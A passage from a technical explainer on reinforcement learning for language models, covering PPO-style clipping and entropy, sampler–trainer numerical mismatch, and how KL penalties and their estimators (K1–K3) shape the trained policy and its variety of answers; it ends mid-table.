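Almost none of this evidence comes from very small pools. The language models in *RL's Razor* saw each prompt once during reinforcement learning, the safety study made one or two passes, and Soubki and colleagues used new questions for every update. The robot experiment comes closest to a small pool, with five attempts collected from each of 100 starting positions for the can at every iteration. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning there too, but Shenfeld and colleagues don't report an R² for the robot.

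Repetition could make distance on the trained tasks overstate or understate the damage elsewhere. The gibberish that Wang and colleagues' model eventually wrote on the sail problem must be extremely unlikely under the starting model, so the distance on that task was probably large. Yet the model kept its accuracy on test problems, where a trainer judging by that distance would have expected far more damage, at least to mathematics.

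The opposite error, in which the distance on the pool is small but the policy has changed a lot elsewhere, would be more dangerous. Trait selection suggests one way a small pool could make this error more likely. If the correct letters in a four-option multiple-choice pool are random, the share of questions with the answer B will typically differ from 25% by about 2.7 percentage points in a pool of 256, and by 0.3 points in a pool of 17,000. The larger imbalance slightly rewards the policy for preferring or avoiding B on every pass through the pool. Other chance features of the pool should have a similar effect, such as tasks that happen to favor a particular style of working. No experiment here has measured how far such habits carry over to other tasks.

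## Keeping each update close to the sampling policy

Trainers already limit how far a single update can move a policy, mostly to keep training stable. These limits measure movement from the policy that produced the latest rollouts, which changes with every batch, whereas a KL anchor measures it from a fixed reference model.

### The clipped objective

The policy gradient is an average over rollouts from the current policy. Each gradient step changes the policy, so the batch sampled before the step is then slightly out of date. The cleanest solution is to discard the batch and sample again, which keeps training fully *on-policy*. But rollouts take a lot of compute, especially for agents, so many trainers take several gradient steps on each batch.

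*Importance weighting* corrects for the change. It multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio

r = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that sampled it

so a token that has become twice as likely counts twice. Strictly, the correction needs the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the ratios of its tokens. That product can be enormous: if each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, it is about 21,000. Most trainers therefore weight each token by its own ratio and accept a small error.

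Even single-token ratios can grow large, so proximal policy optimization (PPO), from which GRPO takes its clipping, limits their effect. For a token with advantage A, the objective is

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A )

where clip(r, a, b) replaces a ratio below a with a and a ratio above b with b. Both values of ε are usually 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it, and take the advantages from the earlier group of eight rollouts with three correct.

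| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio r | r × A | Clipped r × A | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.29 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 1.42 | 1.42 | Kept |
| +1.29 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 1.68 | 1.55 | Removed |
| −0.77 | 0.27 | 0.9 | −0.69 | −0.69 | Kept |
| −0.77 | 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.54 | −0.62 | Removed |
| +1.29 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1.03 | Kept |

In the second row, the objective is 1.55 and stays there for any probability above 0.36, so the token has no gradient. In the last row, a rewarded token has become less likely. It keeps its gradient because the update would raise its probability back toward its value under the sampling policy.

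Clipping does not guarantee that a token stays within the bound. The token in the second row is already past 0.36, perhaps because one step was too large or because updates to other tokens also changed its probability through the shared weights. Clipping removes the token's own gradient, which would push it further, but does not pull it back. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) traces the idea of limiting each update to natural policy gradient and trust-region policy optimization, which limit a divergence between the old and new policies. Among newer methods, GSPO uses ratios for whole sequences, and DPPO again limits a divergence.

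### More updates from the same rollouts

With one update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect. It starts to matter with the second update. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch. They split each batch into as many parts as there were updates and made one update on each part, with ε set to 0.2 for both the lower and upper clipping limits.

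| Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 71.3% |

Most of the entropy loss came with the second update, while pass@64 fell further with the third and fourth. Average accuracy hardly changed.

Jin and colleagues held the other settings fixed, so more updates per batch also meant more gradient steps for the same number of rollouts. The experiment therefore does not show that old samples caused the loss of entropy. When they repeated the comparison with ε_high raised to 0.28, extra updates made entropy rise faster instead, which suggests that extra updates amplify whichever change in entropy the clipping bounds favour.

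### Why the two bounds move entropy in opposite directions

A probability ratio of 1.2 is a small change for a rare token but impossible for one that is already very likely. The next table shows how much a token's logit must change for its ratio to reach each bound, with the other logits fixed.

| Probability when sampled | Logit rise to reach the upper bound | Logit fall to reach the lower bound |
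|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | Out of reach | 1.25 |

Rare tokens reach both bounds first. The upper bound lowers entropy because it mostly stops rare tokens from becoming more likely after a reward, while the lower bound raises entropy because it mostly stops them from becoming rarer after a penalty.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* derives the size of the effect for random rewards, where clipping is the only thing that can shift entropy to first order. Under natural policy gradient, each bound's effect is proportional to the probability of reaching it, multiplied by

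(average of −ln π over the clipped tokens) − H

The lower bound adds this amount to the entropy and the upper bound subtracts it. If a context has two possible tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy H is 0.33 nats and −ln π for the rare token is 2.30, so clipping that token has a strong effect. If all tokens are equally likely, −ln π equals H for every token and the effect disappears. The result therefore depends on pretrained language models putting most of the probability on a few tokens at each point.

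Jin and colleagues' runs mostly fit this account. Raising ε_high to 0.28 prevented the collapse and left entropy at 0.54 nats, above its starting value. Raising ε_low to 0.28 gave the worst collapse, and reducing it to 0.12 kept entropy above the default run's. Removing both bounds gave the second-highest entropy, which makes sense because the upper bound lowers entropy while the lower bound raises it.

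Raising the upper bound did not preserve the model's behaviour. Average pass@64 on the two tests outside mathematics, which covered programming and instruction following, was 49.3%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary GRPO. Of all the clipping variants, the run without clipping had the best pass@64 on those tests, despite its lower entropy. A policy can evidently keep its entropy by spreading probability over new responses while losing some old ones.

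In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the clipping bounds depend on each token's current probability. They first changed the clipping separately for likely tokens (above 0.7) and unlikely ones (below 0.3). Rewarding likely tokens or penalising unlikely ones lowered entropy, while penalising likely tokens or rewarding unlikely ones raised it. They then gave rare tokens wider bounds than common ones. A wider upper bound steadily raised entropy, and a wider lower bound steadily lowered it.

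A trainer can use the two bounds in turn, for instance to raise entropy in the first half of a run and lower it in the second. Another schedule lets entropy fall to a fifth of its starting value, switches to the entropy-raising bound, and switches back when entropy passes a ceiling that falls during training. The reported results on several benchmarks are better than with fixed bounds. But the controller only tracks entropy, so it would not detect a change in which responses the policy favors if entropy stayed the same.

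### Bonuses and selective penalties

An *entropy bonus* acts on entropy more directly, by adding α times the average token entropy to the objective. Choosing α is hard because a large value makes entropy rise sharply and a small one has no effect. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus from He and colleagues, which increases α after each step with entropy below a target and reduces it after every other step. The bonus applies only while entropy is below the target.

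The target was the starting model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts. Entropy dropped sharply before it recovered, and accuracy on AIME 2024 ended higher than in the run without a bonus. Fixed bonuses also reduced the overconfidence that GRPO produced, while a negative bonus, which rewards low entropy, made it worse.

Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act only on high-covariance tokens. The KL penalty in KL-Cov measures distance from the sampling policy, so it does not anchor the model to its starting point.

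None of these methods uses the starting model's probabilities. An entropy bonus is as large for sixteen meaningless continuations as for sixteen correct solutions.

### Stale samples and mismatched arithmetic

Importance weighting and clipping both need the probability that the policy gave each token when sampling it. Large training systems generate rollouts with one program, the *sampler*, and compute gradients with another, the *trainer*. The two programs can compute different values for that probability, for two reasons.

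The first is staleness. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps generating rollouts while the trainer updates the weights, so a rollout can be many versions old by the time the trainer uses it. Agentic tasks make this worse because episodes can last anywhere from minutes to days. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO adds more delay because it can't compute an advantage until the slowest rollout in the group has finished.

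The second reason is numerical. Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out early on that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, so training that looks on-policy is actually off-policy. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* that the sampler produces tokens one at a time while the trainer processes them in batches. This can change the order in which the same numbers are added, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2.

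Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such small errors can wreck a run. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens a probability of 0.50 each and the sampler gives them 0.52 and 0.48. Every rollout earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Sampling the first token raises its logit by 0.5η and sampling the second lowers it by 0.5η, where η is the learning rate. The average change should be zero, but it is

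0.52 × 0.5η − 0.48 × 0.5η = 0.02η

The update moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's. If the sampler were fixed, this movement would stop once the two matched. In reinforcement learning, however, the sampler receives the trainer's new weights and its numerical error again makes the first token slightly too likely, so the trainer keeps moving. This is why supervised fine-tuning can safely use text from a completely different model, while reinforcement learning can collapse because of rounding errors.

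Importance weights, here 0.50/0.52 and 0.50/0.48, remove the pull exactly by bringing the average back to zero. But a token with a probability of 0.0001 in the sampler and 0.002 in the trainer gets a weight of 20, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. *Truncated importance sampling* caps the weight, for example at 2, but this brings back part of the pull.

*Score centering*, Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, calculates the average change and subtracts it. In the example, it subtracts 0.02η from every update to the first logit. The correction is the same whichever token the sampler picked, so a rare token can't make it extremely large. In practice, the method needs only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens at each position, and run times stayed within 1% of normal.

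To test it, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and reduced the sampler's numerical precision. With mild rounding, even an uncorrected policy gradient reached 58% training accuracy. With the most severe rounding, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%. Training with PPO's clipping did not collapse on very stale samples in a smaller model, but it did collapse under rounding errors, presumably because the clipping bounds suit the ratios that a changing policy produces.

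Score centering works less well on stale samples, because it removes the average pull but still measures which tokens led to reward under the old policy. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with importance weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the error that remained under each method. With score centering, the error grew in proportion to the lag in the sampler's weights and reached 2.5 times the ordinary sampling noise in the gradient by step 40, but it stayed within that noise with importance sampling.

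Marek and Ryabinin consider it impractical to eliminate the mismatch because doing so would slow rollouts too much. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the two programs' results identical to the last bit slowed rollouts by only 8.7% on one large model. The paper's method, REINFORCE Zero, first matches the arithmetic and then corrects for staleness with uncapped importance weights. It trained stably for 20,000 updates and could learn from rollouts 64 versions old, at 2.4 times the speed of synchronous training with the same matched arithmetic. These are the developers' own figures. The results suggest that the weights had needed a cap partly because of numerical errors, which importance sampling controls less well than the smoother effects of lag.

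Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* tested these repairs by trying to overfit a 4-billion-parameter model to a small pool of 160 programming tasks, with up to hundreds of passes. Two public recipes reached about 70% reward but did not sustain it, and one collapsed by the eleventh pass. Stricter checks on the format of the agent's commands stopped the collapse, but reward stayed around 80%. Snowflake then matched the precision of an internal state in the two programs, recomputed the sampler's stored calculations after each weight update, and spread the work evenly so that fewer rollouts went stale. Reward rose to about 96% and stayed there.

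Snowflake did not test the three system repairs separately, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. It does suggest that some collapses on small pools come from faulty training systems rather than repetition itself. The test measured only reward on the 160 tasks, so the policy could have narrowed or lost other abilities while still scoring 96%.

### A thousand small steps

Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, each with a probability of 0.5, and every update raises the first answer's logit by 0.01. No probability ever changes by more than 1% in a step, so clipping at 20% never applies. The KL divergence of one step is approximately

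p(1 − p) × 0.01² / 2

which is at most 0.0000125 nats. The divergences of 1,000 steps therefore sum to at most 0.0125 nats. But by then the logit has risen by 10, the first answer has a probability of 0.99995, and the policy is 0.69 nats from where it started, at least 55 times the sum.

The sum is so small because the divergence of a step depends on the square of its size. Ten thousand steps of 0.001 lead to the same policy, and their divergences sum to at most 0.00125 nats. Taking smaller steps therefore lowers the divergence of each update, but the final policy is just as far from the starting policy.

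The divergence from the starting policy also depends on the directions of the steps. If each step of 0.01 were randomly up or down, the logit would typically end about 0.3 from its starting value, and the expected divergence would be about 0.0125 nats. Adding up the divergences of the individual steps would then give a fair estimate. On a small pool, the same tasks tend to push the policy in the same direction on every pass, so the steps accumulate.

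Even if every update stays within the clipping bound, the policy can change a lot over many batches, because each new batch resets the ratio to 1. A token whose probability rises by the full 20% in each batch goes from one in a million to one half in 72 batches. At that rate, four passes over a large pool are enough to double a rare token's probability, and clipping puts no practical limit on the increase over 250 passes through a small pool.

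In a later Arctic-SWE run on 7,500 tasks, the policy got worse in this same gradual way. Once the model had mastered a task, training stopped using it and the training reward counted it as solved. Between steps 350 and 500, the 4-billion-parameter model's actual reward on these retired tasks fell from 0.95 to 0.85, while the training reward barely changed. Snowflake suspects that the model was too small to retain them all, since a 9-billion-parameter model's reward on its own retired tasks changed by at most 0.013.

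## The distribution a KL penalty aims at

Because a KL anchor keeps the same reference model throughout training, we can calculate the policy that would score best on the penalised objective. That policy is the natural starting point for testing the third premise, that limiting the policy's distance from the reference model keeps its answers varied.

### A reweighted copy of the reference policy

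For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Writing R(y) as β ln exp(R(y)/β) brings both sums under one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)) ]

The denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

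Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so π* is the single best policy.

Suppose the reference policy solves a task 10% of the time, and success earns a reward of 1. Its odds of success are 1 to 9, and the optimal policy under the KL penalty has odds exp(1/β) times as large.

| β | Success rate at the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) |
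|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

A policy that always succeeds is at least ln 10 = 2.30 nats from the reference policy, and at β = 0.1 the optimum is already almost that far away. At 0.04 or 0.001, the values in the published runs described earlier, the penalty barely lowers the optimum's success rate on such a task. GRPO also divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a pass-or-fail reward, and this effectively makes β even smaller.

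The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence and then rescales. Korbak and colleagues proposed this reading in 2022, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. At β = 0.5, the evidence term is e² = 7.4 times as large for a correct answer as for a wrong one, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become posterior odds of 7.4 to 9, or 0.82 to 1. On this reading, training is *variational inference*, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a distribution that is easy to sample from.

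On this view, a run can go wrong either because the target is bad or because training fails to reach it. The number of passes affects only whether training reaches the target, because the target π* is the same after one pass as after 250 if the reference stays fixed.

Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account did not explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues. The formula does give such a curve for small distances, where the optimum's gain over the reference is approximately √(2 × KL × variance of the reward). This gain mirrors the worst-case loss that Sabbaghi and colleagues derived. The formula could explain the observation if training passes through policies close to the optima for successively smaller values of β.

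### Two correct answers

Suppose the 10% success rate comes from two correct answers, A with a probability of 9% and B with a probability of 1%. Both earn a reward of 1, so the optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and their ratio stays at 9 to 1 for every β. At β = 0.1, A's probability rises to 90% and B's to 10%, so a group of eight rollouts contains B 57% of the time instead of 8%.

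With a pass-or-fail reward, every correct answer is at least as likely at the optimum as under the reference policy, so pass@k on the trained prompt is at least as high as the reference policy's for every k. Unpenalised updates widen the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, but the optimum keeps that ratio at its reference value. Lowering β therefore does not make B more likely relative to A.

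Small differences in reward can change this substantially. If B earns 0.05 more than A, perhaps because of a small bonus for brevity, then at β = 0.01 the optimum multiplies the ratio of B to A by exp(0.05/0.01) = 148. That moves the ratio from 1 to 9 to about 16 to 1. At β = 0.001 the factor is 5 × 10²¹, which leaves A with almost no probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference keeps a nonzero probability. But A in the last example also keeps a nonzero probability, and no training run would ever sample it, so this guarantee does little to ensure variety.

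### Is collapse built into the objective?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Their argument has four premises.

1. Training with the penalty is distribution matching. The gradient of the objective is −β times the gradient of KL(π ‖ π*), so maximising the objective means moving the policy towards π*.
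2. The reward, the reference policy and β together fix the shape of π*, including the exact ratio between any two answers.
3. If rewards differ and β is small, the highest-scoring answers take nearly all the probability.
4. If rewards are equal, an answer that is rare under the reference stays rare compared with a common one, whatever the value of β.

They conclude that a policy with little variety is often the correct solution to the problem the trainer set. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), adds that this holds regardless of the optimisation algorithm.

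The first two premises follow from the algebra. The third is also right, and it matters most when the reward comes from a scoring model, which rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. The fourth is true, but it amounts to collapse only under GX-Chen and colleagues' definition of variety, which requires every high-reward answer to have a high probability. The 9-to-1 optimum does badly by that definition, but the reference policy's correct answers were just as uneven. With pass-or-fail rewards, the argument explains why the penalty fails to repair an existing imbalance, but not why a policy would become narrower than it was.

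Their main language-model experiment shows the difference. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally if the model used the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which was the more likely choice before training.

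At the optimum, however, the ratio of the two numbers' probabilities should match the starting model's in every run, because both numbers earn the same reward. A model that ends up always answering 2 has moved away from this optimum, since 2 was the less likely answer at the start. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty often fails to prevent narrowing, but the cause must lie at least partly in how training proceeds.

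### How hard the penalty pulls

The objective penalizes losing B very little. A policy that always answers A is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats from an optimum that gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1. Its score is therefore below the maximum by 0.105β, which is 0.004 at β = 0.04 and 0.0001 at β = 0.001. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so a run can lose B entirely and still score close to the maximum.

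The pull back towards the reference ratio is correspondingly slow. In the earlier example of two correct answers and a wrong one, the ratio of the correct answers rose from 1.7 to 2.3 during the first 120 updates without a penalty. Suppose that errors have become rare enough to ignore. If p and q are the probabilities of the correct answers, u is how far the logarithm of their ratio exceeds its reference value, and η is the learning rate, each exact update changes u by

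Δu = −2ηβpq u

At a learning rate of 0.1 and a ratio near 2.3, the penalty halves the excess in about 400 updates at β = 0.04 and about 16,000 at β = 0.001. A 1,000-step run over a pool of 256 tasks updates each task 250 times. That is too short for the weaker penalty to restore the ratio, even though both penalties have the same optimal ratio.

The pull also weakens as an answer gets rarer, because the formula includes both probabilities. The formula assumes exact updates, but a real penalty is an average over rollouts from the current policy, so it leaves out any answer the policy has stopped producing.

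With exact updates, a KL penalty eventually brings the ratio back. Sinha and colleagues argue that it only opposes the pressure towards collapse, which understates its effect in this case, but their experiments support the point in practice. Their GRPO runs on puzzles with many valid answers included a KL penalty, yet the model could produce only 16.0% of the valid answers on the cause-and-effect puzzle, 31.6% on the puzzle about reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and 9.5% on the one about logical rules.

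### Rewards that specify a more even target

A trainer who wants A and B to be equally common can give B a higher reward. By the formula for π*, two answers are equally likely when the rarer one's extra reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the reference. The reference makes A nine times as likely as B, so at β = 0.1, B needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22.

GX-Chen and colleagues turned this into a method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch it finds the good response z with the highest probability under the reference, and gives every other good response y the reward

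R(z) + β ln [ π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ]

Wrong responses keep their ordinary reward, and the new optimum gives all good responses the same probability. On the task with two numbers, many runs with MARA learned the format and still gave 1 and 2 almost equally often.

A harder test used open-ended questions, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a separate model scoring its responses. A second scoring model, not used in training, evaluated the results. The comparison also included RLOO, a method related to GRPO that uses the average reward of the other rollouts in the group as its baseline.

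| Method | Held-out reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard error in the last column is about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a notable gain in distinct answers. Neither version restored the variety of meaning the model had before training. In a drug-design test, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but the structural variety of the molecules was about the same or lower.

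MARA also has a problem that a two-answer example does not show. Its optimum gives every good response the same probability, and a checker that looks only at the final answer accepts an enormous number of strange responses as good. At β = 0.04, a correct response that is 100 nats less likely than z under the reference model receives a bonus of 4, four times the reward for being correct. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, for good responses, MARA is equivalent to replacing the response's own reference probability in the penalty with that of z. Since that probability is the same for every good response, the rest of the penalty acts like an entropy bonus. When Wang and colleagues trained a model for a long time on one problem with an entropy bonus, it wrote correct answers surrounded by gibberish.

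Sinha and colleagues call their own remedy, which divides each reward by its outcome's share of the group, *inverse probability scaling*. With exact probabilities in place of those shares, the logit of outcome i changes at the rate

r_i − p_i Σ r_k

and stops changing when p_i = r_i / Σ r_k, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two equally rewarded outcomes end at 50% each. If one earns 1 and the other 0.95, they end at 51% and 49%, whereas the KL optimum at β = 0.01 multiplies their ratio by 148. Adding a KL penalty moves the target part of the way back towards the reference policy.

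On the puzzles, this raised the share of valid answers the model could produce to 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7%. But the method depends on a good estimate of each outcome's probability. With groups of four, the share on the cause-and-effect puzzle was only 17.6%, and at larger group sizes it varied with no clear pattern. The method also does not apply directly to algorithms such as PPO that train a separate network to predict rewards.

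The designer must also decide which rollouts count as the same outcome. In most mathematics training, all correct solutions to a problem share one final answer. A method that counts final answers therefore scales those solutions equally and does nothing to preserve the variety among them. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect in their grid world, where the policy still reached both end points but used only a few of the routes to each.

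Both teams tested their methods on the same drug-design reward, with the same baseline and budget of 10,000 evaluations. At the stricter threshold, MARA raised the number of molecules from 1,614 to 1,796, and inverse probability scaling raised it from 418 to 1,580. The two gains are not comparable because the baseline results differ between the tests by a factor of almost four.

Other researchers change the target more directly. *SAGE* (2026) uses a guide function to reshape the reference distribution in the penalty, and reports consistent gains in pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics. *Beyond Mode Collapse* trains the policy to match a chosen distribution, and reports a quality score of 43.9% on a set of hard search problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

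### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's own responses and is called the *reverse* KL divergence in machine learning. The *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses. Only the forward divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving one of the reference's answers falls to zero.

Textbooks describe reverse KL as *mode-seeking* and forward KL as *mass-covering*. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one hump, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast arises because the bell curve can't match the target. A flexible model can match both humps, and then both divergences are zero.

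They also derive the optimum for a reward with a forward penalty:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep their reference ratio here as well. For pass-or-fail rewards, the direction of the penalty makes no difference to the balance between correct answers at the optimum.

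It does make a difference elsewhere. The middle columns below use the earlier task, which the reference solves 10% of the time. The last two columns are for a separate prompt with only two answers, which are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.05.

| β | Success, reverse | Success, forward | Ratio of the two answers, reverse | Ratio, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
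| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | 99% | 148 | 10 |
| 0.001 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 5 × 10²¹ | 100 |

With a weak forward penalty, the slightly worse answer still has a probability of about 1%, enough to appear regularly in training, whereas a reverse penalty of the same strength eliminates it. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward penalty does not ensure an even spread, but it concentrates the policy far less than a reverse penalty does when rewards differ slightly.

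Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use experiments to argue for mass-covering penalties in *The Choice of Divergence*. They blame reverse KL for forcing the policy towards a single solution. The equal-reward optimum contradicts this, so their results still need an explanation. In their method, DPH-RL, the starting model first attempts each training prompt eight times. The prompts it nearly always solves form an easier set, and the rest form a harder set. The policy then trains on the harder set with the reward and no penalty. On the easier set, it trains only to stay close to the starting model, using stored correct responses.

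The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for the Bird benchmark and tested it on Bird, on a second query benchmark called Spider, and on six sets of mathematics problems. DPH-JS uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. They tried three strengths of this penalty. The Bird and Spider figures here are for the strongest, which also gave the best single-attempt accuracy on Bird.

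| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird pass@16 | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results on Bird. The large differences were on the other tests, especially in mathematics, where the model with a reverse penalty did worse than the one with no penalty. That is a bad result for an ordinary KL anchor, which is meant to protect abilities outside the pool.

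The comparison doesn't isolate the direction of the penalty, because DPH-RL also changes which prompts receive a penalty, removes the reward from the easy ones, and supplies stored correct answers for them. With stored responses, the forward penalty amounts to supervised training on the starting model's own successes, and Li and colleagues describe it as rehearsal. Even a little rehearsal helped, as DPH-JS reached 73.5% on Bird pass@16 and 87.2% on Spider when they rehearsed only the 692 prompts (about 8% of the pool) that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. When they applied both the reward and the rehearsal to every prompt, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO.

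Rehearsal is also the most likely way to reconcile these results with the theory. The forward and reverse penalties may have similar optima, but they use samples from different models. The reverse penalty is estimated on the policy's own rollouts, so an answer that the policy has stopped giving no longer contributes to it. The forward penalty uses a stored set of the starting model's responses, which still contains that answer, and every pass over the set raises the answer's probability again.

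On a small pool, that advantage depends on how many responses the trainer stores. The basic forward version of DPH-RL keeps one per prompt, so its loss is lowest when the policy always gives that response. Over 250 passes, a penalty meant to preserve variety could teach the model a single answer to each easy prompt. Li and colleagues kept all eight responses per prompt in the version with 692 prompts, which reduces the risk.

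## Measuring the penalty and choosing its strength and reference

The formula for the penalised optimum assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the KL divergence. In practice, trainers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and some widely used code turns that estimate into a different penalty or none. The second premise, that the penalty limits distance, therefore depends on the implementation as well as β.

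### Three estimates from one token

For each token in a rollout, the trainer knows two probabilities, π under the current policy and π_ref under the reference. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three ways of estimating the KL divergence from them. Their common names are K1, K2 and K3:

- K1 = ln(π/π_ref)
- K2 = ½ [ln(π/π_ref)]²
- K3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref)

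Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some point in a response.

| Token | Policy | Reference | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.173 | 0.180 | 0.173 |

The true divergence is 0.173 nats, so K1 and K3 are unbiased and K2 is slightly too high. K1 is noisy, with a per-sample standard deviation of 0.57, and it can be negative although a KL divergence never is. K3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to K1. This term averages to zero over the policy's samples and here cuts the standard deviation to 0.11, which explains why trainers use K3.

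A trainer who monitors K3 can miss narrowing, because K3 is usually too low when the policy has almost stopped giving an answer that the reference still gives. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a single token decides between them, and the policy now picks the rarer one once in a million samples. The divergence is 0.105 nats. K1 gives 0.105 on almost every sample, but K3 gives only 0.005 on those samples. The rest of K3's average comes from the one sample in a million where its value is about 100,000.

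The model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so a trainer can also calculate the exact divergence at each position instead of estimating it from the sampled token. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) derive a lower-variance estimator of this kind, along with an unbiased estimate of its gradient, in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. In the example, the estimator would give 0.105 every time.

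### Why an unbiased estimate can give the wrong gradient

The policy's parameters affect the KL divergence by changing both the log ratio for each response and how often each response appears in the average. If a trainer puts the estimate directly into the loss, the software differentiates the log ratio but treats the samples as fixed, so the gradient omits the parameters' effect on how often each response appears.

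With K1, the second effect is the whole gradient. The software instead computes the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own samples, whose expected value is zero, so the penalty adds noise to the updates without pulling the policy toward the reference. With K3, the software computes the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Tang and Munos call this result incidental because it comes entirely from the optional noise-reducing term. K2 is a biased measurement of the divergence, but differentiating it gives the right gradient.

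The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number and let the policy gradient account for the sampling. This gives the right gradient with K1 but not with K3. The next table shows the average change in each token's logit in the example, per unit of β and learning rate.

| Token | Correct push (K1 in the reward or K2 in the loss) | K1 in the loss | K3 in the loss | K3 in the reward |
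|---|---|---|---|---|
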